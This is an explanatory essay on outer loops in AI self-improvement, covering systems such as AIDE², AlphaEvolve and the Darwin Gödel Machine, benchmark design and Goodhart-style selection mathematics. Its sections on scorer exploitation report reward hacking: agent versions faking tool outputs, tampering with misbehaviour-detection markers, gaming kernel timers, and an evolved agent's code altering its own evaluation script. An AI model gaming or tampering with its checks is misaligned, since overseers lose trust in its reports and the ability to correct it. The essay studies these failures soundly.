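# Verifiable outer loops in AI self-improvement: how far automatic scoring can guide progress towards goals that are hard to measure

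## What an outer loop is and why it needs a score

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then helps build the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about this prospect in 1965, and parts of it are now ordinary engineering. Language models, which generate the text in chatbots and coding tools, write code for AI R&D (the research and engineering that produce better AI systems). Several research groups also let these models rewrite the programs that direct the models' own work.

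Some writers use the word "recursive" strictly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts self-improvement as recursive only if a retained change alters how the next improvement is made. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires the system to revise the mechanism behind its later updates, though a person may still approve each step. By that standard, much of what is called recursive self-improvement is only repeated improvement. For example, AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving computer programs, works under rules that stay largely fixed.

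All of these systems, recursive or not, run a four-step cycle called the *outer loop*. A person or program proposes a change to the AI system, such as a different training recipe or a new way of storing notes between attempts. The next step is to build the new version, which may mean editing a few lines of code or training a model from scratch. The new version is then tested. If it does better than the current version, it becomes the starting point for the next proposal; otherwise it is discarded. *Rehearse* (2026), a paper on automated machine-learning research, gives the plainest form of the cycle: propose a modification, run a full training job, and keep the change if the metric improves.

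The *inner loop* is the training or problem-solving that goes on inside one version, between two decisions of the outer loop. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system called AIDE² in which both are easy to see. In its inner loop a research agent (a language model inside a program that lets it run code and act on the results) edits the code for some task until a fixed budget in dollars runs out, and then hands back one solution. In its outer loop a second agent rewrites the first one. The rule for keeping a rewrite is short enough to write out. Let r be the score that the agent's chosen solution earns on one task, measured on data the agent never saw. The grade g of agent a is the average over all T tasks:

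g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

After each rewrite, the loop keeps whichever agent has the highest score g so far. Illegible code or dangerous behaviour affects whether an agent is kept only if it changes g. A person could choose instead, by reading the code and watching the agent work, but then the loop could run only as fast as that person could review agents.

"Outer loop" also has an older meaning in meta-learning, the study of learning procedures that improve with experience. There, the inner loop is a model adapting to one task, and the outer loop adjusts what the model starts from, such as its initial parameters, according to how well it does after adapting. That outer loop often uses calculus on continuous quantities, whereas the outer loop of self-improvement accepts or discards whole rewrites. The two are still related, and Srikanth and colleagues use the term "bi-level optimization",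 which meta-learning researchers also use, to describe AIDE².

### Scores and what they stand for

A driving test has most of the important parts of an outer loop. The examiner is the *verifier*, which judges a result. In an AI system's outer loop, the verifier may be a proof checker, a test suite, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a second model acting as judge, or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "verifier" only for checkers that come with a guarantee of soundness, and calls the others judges. The number of faults is the *score*, which the verifier returns and the loop uses for selection. The *target* is what the people running the loop want, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the driving test, the target is someone who will drive safely for the next forty years.

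A learner driver who practises only on the streets around the test centre will make fewer faults on the day but be scarcely any safer elsewhere. The difference between improvement on the score and improvement on the target is the *score–target gap*. The usual defence is a *held-out test*, whose contents and results are both hidden from the improving system while it searches. For the learner, this could be a route they have never driven. In AIDE², the grade on the private data is held out from the inner agents, which never see that data. But it is an ordinary score for the outer loop, which reads every grade and uses it to choose. Srikanth and colleagues therefore used four further benchmarks, none of which had influenced the selection, to check whether the gains were more than a good fit to the grade.

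Held-out tests also become less reliable over time. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI stopped using one of the most popular coding benchmarks, partly because test material had ended up in models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". If driving schools are paid by their pass rate, for example, the pass rate will soon be a less reliable guide to which schools turn out good drivers. This can happen even if no school cheats, as long as each one concentrates on raising its pass rate.

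*Reward hacking* is a narrower term for raising the score in a way that does not serve the target. Some learner drivers hear that examiners watch for mirror checks, so they make a show of turning their heads without looking in the mirrors. AI agents do this kind of thing too, and Srikanth and colleagues devised a way to measure one form of it. They had agents write faster kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then used the kernels in training runs of real models to see how much of the speed-up remained.

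The inner loop also uses scores. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and in *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) a program identifies them by checking the answer. For a competition maths problem, the model writes out a solution, the program compares the final number with an answer key, and training makes working that led to a correct answer more likely next time. The program does not check the working, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

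### Why checking is often cheaper than producing

All of this would be hopeless if judging a result cost as much as producing it. Often it costs far less. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), calls this the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. (The layperson can see that the photographs load, at any rate. Whether the site leaks passwords is another matter, and a cheap check is often a check on a narrower target than the one people had in mind.)

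People can also make solutions easier to check by doing some work in advance. Reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but a thorough set of test cases, once written, can check any number of solutions with almost no further work. An answer key does the same for maths. Being able to reuse this early work is a large part of the attraction for an outer loop, which may go through a hundred candidates in a week.

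In other kinds of work, checking an answer is not much easier than producing it, and is sometimes harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Following another person's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own, and fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei's extreme example is a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years.

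From these examples he concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he calls this verifier's law. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it ranks solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them. As evidence he points out that most benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. Wei notes, however, that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. His evidence is therefore limited, since it comes almost entirely from checkable tasks and shows little about how AI would have done on others. The part about speed is more convincing, because a learner that gets many clear verdicts an hour will improve faster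 than one that gets a few unclear ones a year.

In the outer loop, where the candidate is itself an AI system, evaluating a change can take much more work than proposing it, which is the reverse of the inner loop. A language model can write a change to an agent in a few minutes, but finding out whether the changed agent is better means running it on many tasks, which takes hours and has to be paid for. In AIDE², evaluating a candidate cost far more than proposing it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built a self-improving system in which the evaluator improves too, also attributed almost all of their expense to evaluation.

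### A coding assistant and its chain of stand-ins

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant, a language model that repairs and extends other people's software, and wants to improve it with an outer loop. The developer's ultimate goal is software that customers value. No test can measure that the same day, so the developer uses a substitute that is quicker to measure, and then an even quicker substitute for that one.

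The nearest score is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text or code and can be read very quickly. In autoresearch, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent changes how a small model is trained and judges each attempt by a closely related measure, the prediction error on text kept out of training. Each run lasts exactly five minutes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour and roughly a hundred overnight, according to *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* from Garry's List.

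A model with a lower loss isn't necessarily a better programmer, so the next stand-in is a benchmark score. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 problem reports from real software projects, with hidden tests to score each repair. Getting this score takes longer than measuring loss, because the assistant has to read the code, edit it, run it and try again on each task. AIDE² got through a hundred versions in eight days, or about one every two hours. That gives only a rough idea of the pace, because its tasks were AI research problems, not software repairs.

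A patch (a proposed change to the code) can pass the tests and still be rejected by the project's maintainers. To find out whether they would accept it, the developer has to ask them, and they have other things to do. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) studies nf-core, a community that maintains software for analysing scientific data, and reports a median wait of 0.39 days (just over nine hours) for an accepted human patch. Patches from bots other than two common updating services waited nearly five days, and the maintainers accepted only about half of them. Reviewing the patches also takes work. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers reviewed 296 contributions by hand, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry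 test would get rejected*. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR cautions that the AI agents, unlike a human contributor, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

Even the acceptance of a patch is only a proxy for its quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 proposed changes in which the author's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the odds of acceptance more than the presence of tests did. It also cites work on 1,210 accepted bug fixes, where acceptance was a weak indicator of the quality of the code afterwards.

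The chain ends with *economic usefulness*, the value a system adds to work people want done, after the costs of checking, correcting and integrating its output. Customers take months to judge this, as they see whether the software breaks and decide whether to renew their subscriptions. By then the developer may have replaced the assistant several times, and it is hard to say which change made the difference. Businesses tend to use substitute measures here too. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* gives the example of the number of support tickets closed, which can rise without making customers happier.

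Each link therefore takes longer and costs more to measure than the one before, from five minutes on a graphics chip to months of activity in other people's businesses. When the last link is the one that matters, running the loop on the early links means hoping that the later ones follow. But a loop can act only on differences that its test detects. If two versions of the assistant pass the same tests, but only one writes code that a maintainer can still understand in five years, the loop treats them as equal. Iacob and colleagues saw a general form of this problem when they ran a long search against a fixed evaluation. The search stalled because once all the candidates were strong, their scores no longer distinguished them.

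The optimists answer that much of AI R&D is easy enough to check for systems to train on it directly. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research takes this view in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt*. Optimists like him also expect good *transfer*, meaning that skill gained on scored tasks will carry over to other tasks, including those at the far end of the chain.

Tom Reed gives a sceptical answer in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that a system improving itself against benchmarks inside a data centre would only appear to be approaching superintelligence, because its gains would fail to generalise beyond the laboratory. In his view, the signal such a system lacks comes from customers and markets, and AI companies can get it only by deploying their systems in the world, which is slow and expensive.

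## Systems that improve themselves against a fixed test

Greenblatt and Reed disagree about goals that are hard to measure. Several groups have built outer loops and published results for goals that a program can score without waiting for people. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement, in which the system changes but the external test that scores it stays the same. In open-ended self-improvement, the system would also revise the test. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

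### The shared algorithm

The systems differ more in vocabulary than in structure. A blog post, *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sets ten methods side by side and reduces them to a single loop of four lines. With an archive of earlier versions added, the loop looks like this:

```
archive = [(first_version, evaluate(first_version))]

while budget remains:
    parent = select(archive)         # which version to build on
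    child  = propose_edit(parent)    # a language model rewrites part of it
    if child runs:
        archive.add(child, evaluate(child))

return the version in archive with the highest score
```

The simplest selection rule always builds on the best version so far, so the archive needs only one entry. This can trap the search, because the rule rejects changes that lower the score now but make a larger gain possible later. Some systems therefore keep older versions and return to them. Iacob and colleagues explain that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, goes further by ranking each agent by how well its descendants score, so an edit with a delayed benefit can still be selected.

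In all the systems below, people wrote `evaluate` and the search could not officially change it. They also chose the problem and the budget.

### From evolving programs to rewriting agents

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, applied the loop to mathematics. A language model wrote short programs, an evaluator ran and scored them, and the model used the better ones to write the next. FunSearch improved solutions to mathematical problems but did not change the AI system, so it was a forerunner of the outer loop rather than a full example. Its problems suited the method well, because when a program constructs a mathematical object and a checker confirms that the object is valid and larger than any known before, the score closely matches what the mathematician wanted.

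AlphaEvolve, Google's 2025 successor, applied the same idea to a wider range of algorithms, including some that Google uses to build AI. According to the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's well-known method takes 49. It also made one of the kernels used to train Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. Both are Google's own results. Anyone can check the matrix method by working through it and counting the multiplications, but the kernel's speed is harder for outsiders to confirm because it depends on Google's hardware and on how the kernel behaves in a real training run.

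The faster kernel shortened Gemini's training, a small example of an AI system speeding up the production of its successor. The 23% speedup applies only to that kernel. If a kernel accounted for a tenth of a training run (an invented figure), making it 23% faster would shorten the whole run by about 2%. Google's engineers still decided what to optimise and how to measure it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, is a coding agent that edits its own source code. It is named after the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the newer system tests each edited agent on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and adds successful versions to an archive. The agent's SWE-bench score rose from 20%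 to 50%, according to its developers' figures, which *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* repeats.

That is a large gain, but SWE-bench also guided the search, so the figure alone cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to other tasks. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the original system scored close to zero on tasks outside programming unless people adapted it by hand. People also kept control of verification and the fixed procedure that generated instructions for each self-edit.

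Karpathy's autoresearch, the five-minute training loop, changes a single file of training code. Two blog posts report his results from about 700 experiments, of which about 20 produced changes worth keeping. *Recursive Self-Improvement* records that these changes together cut the time needed to train a model to the quality of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. At five minutes each, 700 experiments would take about 58 hours if run one after another. An agent that tests its changes on the same held-out text 700 times also has many chances to fit them to that text. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the changes still helped on a model with twice as many layers, which is more persuasive evidence because that model was outside the loop, although it was similar to the original. Karpathy chose the time limit, the metric and the file the agent could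 change.

### Eight days of AIDE²

Weco AI's AIDE² has the most thorough published tests of whether its gains hold outside the loop. Weco first reported the work in July 2026 and published a full paper in September. All the results come from Weco itself, which compared the new agents with a product its own staff had developed.

AIDE² changes the *harness*, the code around a model that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search, and leaves the language models as they are. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco research agent. Its tasks came from three kinds of AI R&D: training machine-learning models, devising algorithms for contest-style puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The dollar budget was fixed, so no version could win by spending more.

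In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The best grade (the average private score defined earlier) rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's hand-built agent, which took two years to develop, scored 0.749 on the same scale. Two other complete runs also produced improvements but kept only two and four rewrites, fewer than this headline run.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested four agents on the benchmarks that were not used for selection. Version 47 was the best agent halfway through the run, and version 85 was the best at the end. Higher values are better in every row, and the figure after ± is one standard error.

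| Outside benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

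Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence that the loop found something more general than tricks for its own tasks. The weather result is the most surprising, though it comes from a single task. The selection tasks contained nothing about weather or physics, yet each evolved agent made much the same changes to the forecasting model on all three attempts. The starting agent and the hand-built one each found a comparable solution at most once.

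The comparison with the hand-built agent is less impressive than "eight days against two years" suggests. Version 85 is level with the hand-built agent on FML-Bench, and its lead on MLE-Bench is about as large as the uncertainty. Its clearest win is on ALE-Bench, but there the hand-built agent did no better than the stripped-down agent the loop started from, so the two years of work evidently went into other things. Of the four benchmarks, only ALE-Bench shows a clear gain from version 47 to version 85, the second half of the run.

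Much of what the loop discovered is routine improvement in how the agent manages its attempts and prompts. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and pasted the full history of its attempts into most of its prompts. Version 85 divides its effort among five styles of solution, from conservative to aggressive. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues it in a different style. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt about seven times shorter on MLE-Bench and about fifty times shorter on ALE-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

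The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, but the new harness also raised the ALE-Bench scores of stronger models that the loop had never used. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and with Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the three models tested there, the difference between the old and new harnesses was within the margin of error. A better harness may help less when a model already performs well with a poor one.

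### Testing the gains on hidden tasks

Most self-improvement results are checked much less rigorously than these. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes, for instance, that the average gain of 14.5% reported for HarnessX, another system for evolving harnesses, was measured entirely on the tasks it had evolved against. Even careful developers choose their own tasks, budgets and baselines, so gains are hard to compare between systems.

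Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, tried to fix this with a common test. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, give a language model a small agent and ask it to improve that agent's harness. The model inside the agent stays the same. The tasks fall into three sets:

- On the development tasks, the optimiser (the model doing the improving) sees each input, each result and a record of what the agent did.
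- On the validation tasks it sees only an average score.
- The test tasks stay on a separate server, which runs them only after the optimiser has named its final version.

The optimiser's budget allows only four full passes through each of the first two sets. It also has no access to the test server, so keeping the test secret does not depend on the optimiser following an instruction.

For comparison across tasks, the benchmark reports the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved. If s₀ is the starting agent's score on the hidden tasks and s₁ the final agent's, both between 0 and 1, the gain is

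g = (s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the starting agent scored 0.341. The best optimiser, Claude Opus 5, achieved an average gain (g) of 0.63, which corresponds to a final score of about 0.76. A negative g means the optimiser made the agent worse.

Across 111 runs with five optimiser models, results varied widely. Opus 5 achieved 0.48 on a document-research task and 0.29 on a set of command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6 Terra's gains on both were too small to distinguish from zero. A series of five GPT releases improved steadily on OfficeQA, from 0.03 to 0.49, so newer models were better at improving agents, at least within that family.

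In most runs, the final agent's score on the hidden tasks was lower than the best validation score from the optimiser's search. Ursekar and colleagues do not claim to know why. The optimiser may have picked versions that suited the validation tasks by luck, or the hidden tasks may have been harder. In either case, a developer who reported the best validation score would usually have overstated the result.

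The agents did improve on unseen tasks, but they were deliberately basic to start with. Three were simple working programs and the fourth did not work at all. A coding assistant that a company has spent years developing has fewer easy repairs left, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well an optimiser would improve it.

### When the search exploits its scorer

A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a cheat if the cheat scores highest. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs show that some versions faked the output of tools they were supposed to have used, and some tampered with the markers its developers used to detect misbehaviour. The developers could discover this because humans did the final checking. If the agent had been able to edit the checks as freely as the rest of its code, the developers could have learned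 very little from a higher score.

Agents can also exploit a fixed test without tampering with it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by agents to optimise code, using some tests that the agents could see and others that they could not. It reports reward hacking in 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels, and in 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench. These rates are high for tasks with exact numerical scores. A timer measures a kernel's speed precisely, but if it times the kernel on one fixed input, the agent may produce code that is fast on that input and slow or broken on others.

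Against this background, Weco's result is encouraging. In the kernel experiment described earlier, Srikanth and colleagues counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster on its own but, inside a real training run, crashed or lost over half of that speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the hand-built agent. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's blog post, says the July report gave 63% and 34% for the two agents in the evolved line. The selection tasks had not included kernels, and the grade did not directly measure cheating.

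These percentages come from only 38 combinations of kernel and training run, so the lead over the hand-built agent is about three cases. The fall from 55% to 32% is about nine cases, which is harder to dismiss. The definition also counts unintentional failures, since a kernel written without any attempt to game the timing may still fail in a real model.

The most likely explanation is that the public and private scores were separate, so an agent gained nothing by inflating only the public score, which was the one it could see. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score could have accepted them.

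Noqta credits the reduction in cheating to defences the loop built for itself, including a rule against picking solutions whose high scores looked like flukes. But when Srikanth and colleagues replayed that rule on the outside benchmarks, it had never changed which solution the agent chose. They do not claim to know which rewrites reduced the cheating.

One of the changes is hard to classify. The private scoring script for one task had a bug that failed every test case whenever one crashed, and version 85 contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, which is reassuring about this particular rewrite. But it also means that code from the loop could affect how part of its own evaluation ran, which the separation of scores was meant to prevent. Some of the rise in the grade may come from the repair.

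### What the successful loops have in common

The gains that held up best came from loops whose score was close to the target. In AlphaEvolve's case the target was a method with fewer multiplications, and its evaluator could count them. Karpathy wanted a model to learn more in a given time, and prediction error after five minutes of training is a fair measure of that, at least for small models. The evidence for AIDE² is more mixed. Its target, a better research agent, was vaguer, and Weco had to approximate it with varied tasks and private data.

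Speed matters because most proposals fail. Autoresearch kept about 3% of its changes and AIDE² about 7% of its rewrites. At five minutes an attempt, a 3% success rate yields a useful change every few hours. If each attempt needed a month of customer feedback, the same rate would yield one about every three years.

The score also has to be roughly the same each time a version is tested. This was hard to achieve with AIDE², because its agents take a different path on every run and the evaluation of their solutions can vary too. Weco ran each task several times and averaged the results, but some differences between versions were still smaller than the variation between runs. A lucky score does lasting damage because all later rewrites start from the version that got it.

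These successes have the same limit as Wei's evidence, since developers naturally build such loops where they already have a good score.

### Improving the system and improving its ability to improve

For self-improvement to accelerate, each version must be better than the last at producing its successor. A rising task score is not enough to show this, because a coding assistant can get better at its tasks without getting better at designing coding assistants.

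The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the assumption that an agent that programs better should also be better at reprogramming itself. This is plausible for coding, but learning to judge scientific papers does not teach an agent to edit software. Researchers from Meta, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere responded with "hyperagents", which put the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies the agent in one editable program, so that the second part can also rewrite itself. The Decoder reports that in the developers' tests, the score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.71, against 0.63 for an established fixed method. The score for designing robot rewards rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The first agents were very simple, with a single call to a language model, which left plenty of room for improvement. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*,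 some of the changes, such as better storage of notes, also helped in later runs and on other tasks, which is some evidence that the agents got better at improving themselves. The agents could not change the scoring code.

*Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, with two loops that use the same language model. The first adjusts the training of a neural network, as in Karpathy's project. The second reads the first loop's code, looks for bottlenecks and writes new search methods for it. The paper leaves rewriting the second loop for future work.

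Gains can also fail to accumulate. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so no improved model made the next edit.

AIDE² has a similar gap, despite the word "recursive" in its paper's title. Each accepted rewrite became the starting code for the next, but Weco's hand-built agent, rather than any of the improved ones, did the rewriting throughout the eight days.

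Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately, in what they call the ignition test. They compared version 47 with the hand-built agent as the agent in charge of the outer loop. Each ran the loop three times for 50 steps, always starting with version 47 as the agent to be improved. The average final grades were 0.780 under version 47 and 0.782 under the hand-built agent. Grades reached their final range after about 20 steps under version 47 and about 40 under the hand-built agent, but with three runs each, that difference in speed could easily be chance.

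Srikanth and colleagues therefore call the result inconclusive. They claim that the loop made the agent better at AI research tasks and that the gains carried over to other benchmarks. On running the loop itself, they claim only that the improved agent was not obviously worse. Weco wrote in the July report, as quoted by Noqta, that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system". A firmer answer would need many more runs of the whole loop, with every final agent tested on the outside benchmarks, and the researchers judged this too expensive.

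## How much real improvement survives selection on an imperfect score

How much lucky scores harm an outer loop depends on how noisy the score is and how many candidates are compared, and in a simple case one formula accounts for both.

### Choosing the best of n candidates

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant has n candidate versions and keeps the one with the highest score. Each version has a true value V, which is what the developer cares about, and a score equal to V plus an error E. Assume that V and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. Their standard deviations, σV and σE, measure how much each varies between candidates.

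The expected true value of the winner follows in three steps:

1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(σV² + σE²).
2. The highest of n scores is on average zₙ times this, where zₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. A high score is part value and part luck, on average in proportion to the two variances, so a share σV² / (σV² + σE²) of the winner's score is real.

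Multiplying the winner's score by the real share gives its expected gain over an average candidate:

gain = zₙ · σV² / √(σV² + σE²)

The table sets σV to 1, so it expresses gains in units of the spread in true value among the candidates.

| Candidates (n) | zₙ | True gain if σE = 1 | True gain if σE = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.02 |
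| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.54 |

With 1,000 candidates and σE = 1, the winner scores about 4.6, and half of that, about 2.3, is real improvement. With σE = 3, the winner scores about 10.2, but only a tenth of that, about 1.0, is real, so the second developer has a worse assistant despite the higher score.

Adding candidates raises the gain slowly, because zₙ grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n. When σE is 3, a thousand times as many candidates raise the gain from 1.02 to 1.54. Measuring each candidate better takes far fewer runs. If the error is independent from run to run, averaging nine runs per candidate cuts σE from 3 to 1 and raises the gain to 2.29. Using the same 9,000 runs to test 9,000 candidates once each would give about 1.2. Averaging does not reduce an error that recurs on every run, such as one caused by a test suite that never checks for security holes.

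Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the proportional split in step 3 and show that it holds approximately for errors with other distributions, provided the errors are small and bounded. Under these assumptions, the expected true value always rises with the score. Noise removes much of the benefit of selection, but on average the winner is still at least as good as a random pick.

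An outer loop also differs from a single contest because it draws its next candidates from around the last winner. If the candidates vary as widely as before and the errors are fresh each round, the gains add up. When σE is 3, ten rounds of 100 candidates would then yield a total gain of 7.9, compared with 1.02 for one round of 1,000. Animal breeders use the same arithmetic and call the share in step 3 heritability. But some errors are inherited too. If a version scores well because of a trick in its code, its descendants inherit the trick, and the gap between score and target accumulates along with the gains.

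### When more selection buys little or does harm

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of Goodhart effect, and the formula describes only the mildest.

- In the *regressional* type, the score is the target plus noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- In the *extremal* type, the score follows the target over the usual range and stops doing so at the extremes. Longer answers may be better ones up to a point, after which extra length adds nothing.
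- In the *causal* type, something else raises both the score and the target, so raising the score directly leaves the target where it was. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- In the *adversarial* type, an agent manipulates the score, as some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine did when they faked the output of tools.

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional type the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In an outer loop, this correction mainly lowers the developer's expectations. It changes which candidate is chosen only when some have been tested more thoroughly than others, because otherwise every score shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same.

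#### Rare, very large errors

If a score is exact except for a bug that adds 20 points to one candidate in a thousand, regardless of quality, the top scorer among 100 candidates has a true quality of 2.27 on average, close to the 2.51 that a perfect score would give. That average falls to 1.37 with 1,000 candidates and 0.89 with 3,000. A wider search is more likely to include a candidate that triggers the bug, and any such candidate outscores every candidate that doesn't.

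In this invented case the decline eventually reverses, because with enough candidates several share the largest bonus, and selection among them depends on true value again. A *heavy-tailed* error has no largest bonus, and its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, as those of financial returns do. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one is enormous and the other is ordinary.

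*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that extreme selection on a score can achieve nothing when the error has a heavy tail. The proof assumes that V and E are independent, that V has a finite average, and that E has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above) while V's tail is sufficiently lighter. If only candidates scoring above a threshold are kept, and the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the survivors falls back to the average of all the candidates. If the error instead has a light enough tail, as a normal error does, and V has no upper limit, the survivors' average true value grows without limit.

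*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the score's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, score and target are negatively correlated among the top scores. A developer comparing two of the highest-scoring candidates should then expect the lower-scoring one to be better.

To see whether real scores have such errors, Kwa and colleagues examined *reward models*, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot texts looked close to normally distributed. Scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret, and a search for strings with extreme scores found no score large enough to matter. These results are reassuring about the models they tested, but a light-tailed score does not strictly prove a light-tailed error, and no search could cover more than a tiny fraction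 of possible texts.

Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on the true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is normal with standard deviation 1. Middling candidates, with V between −1 and 1, have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the expected true value falls to zero under extreme selection, because an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a middling candidate with a huge error than from an extraordinary candidate scored perfectly. A coding benchmark could have this flaw if it graded excellent and hopeless patches accurately but often mistook superficial ones for good.

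The size of the errors also depends on whether the score is bounded. A percentage of tests passed cannot exceed 100, so its error cannot have a heavy tail, whereas a reported speed-up can be almost any size if a program skips the work that the timer is meant to measure. Capping the score removes the extreme errors, and Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed score where one fits the target. They give a stock-trading agent as an example of a bad fit, because capped rewards would give it no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

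#### Goods that the score leaves out

Selection can also do harm when the score has no statistical error but omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score.

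Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the system raises the score, it takes attention away from diversity and well-being. At first the total rises too, because revenue and engagement were scarce, and it peaks at 20 when there are 5 units of each good. The score is only 10 at that point, so the system keeps raising it. It ends with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being. The score and the total are then both 14.1, which is less than the total of 16 the site started with.

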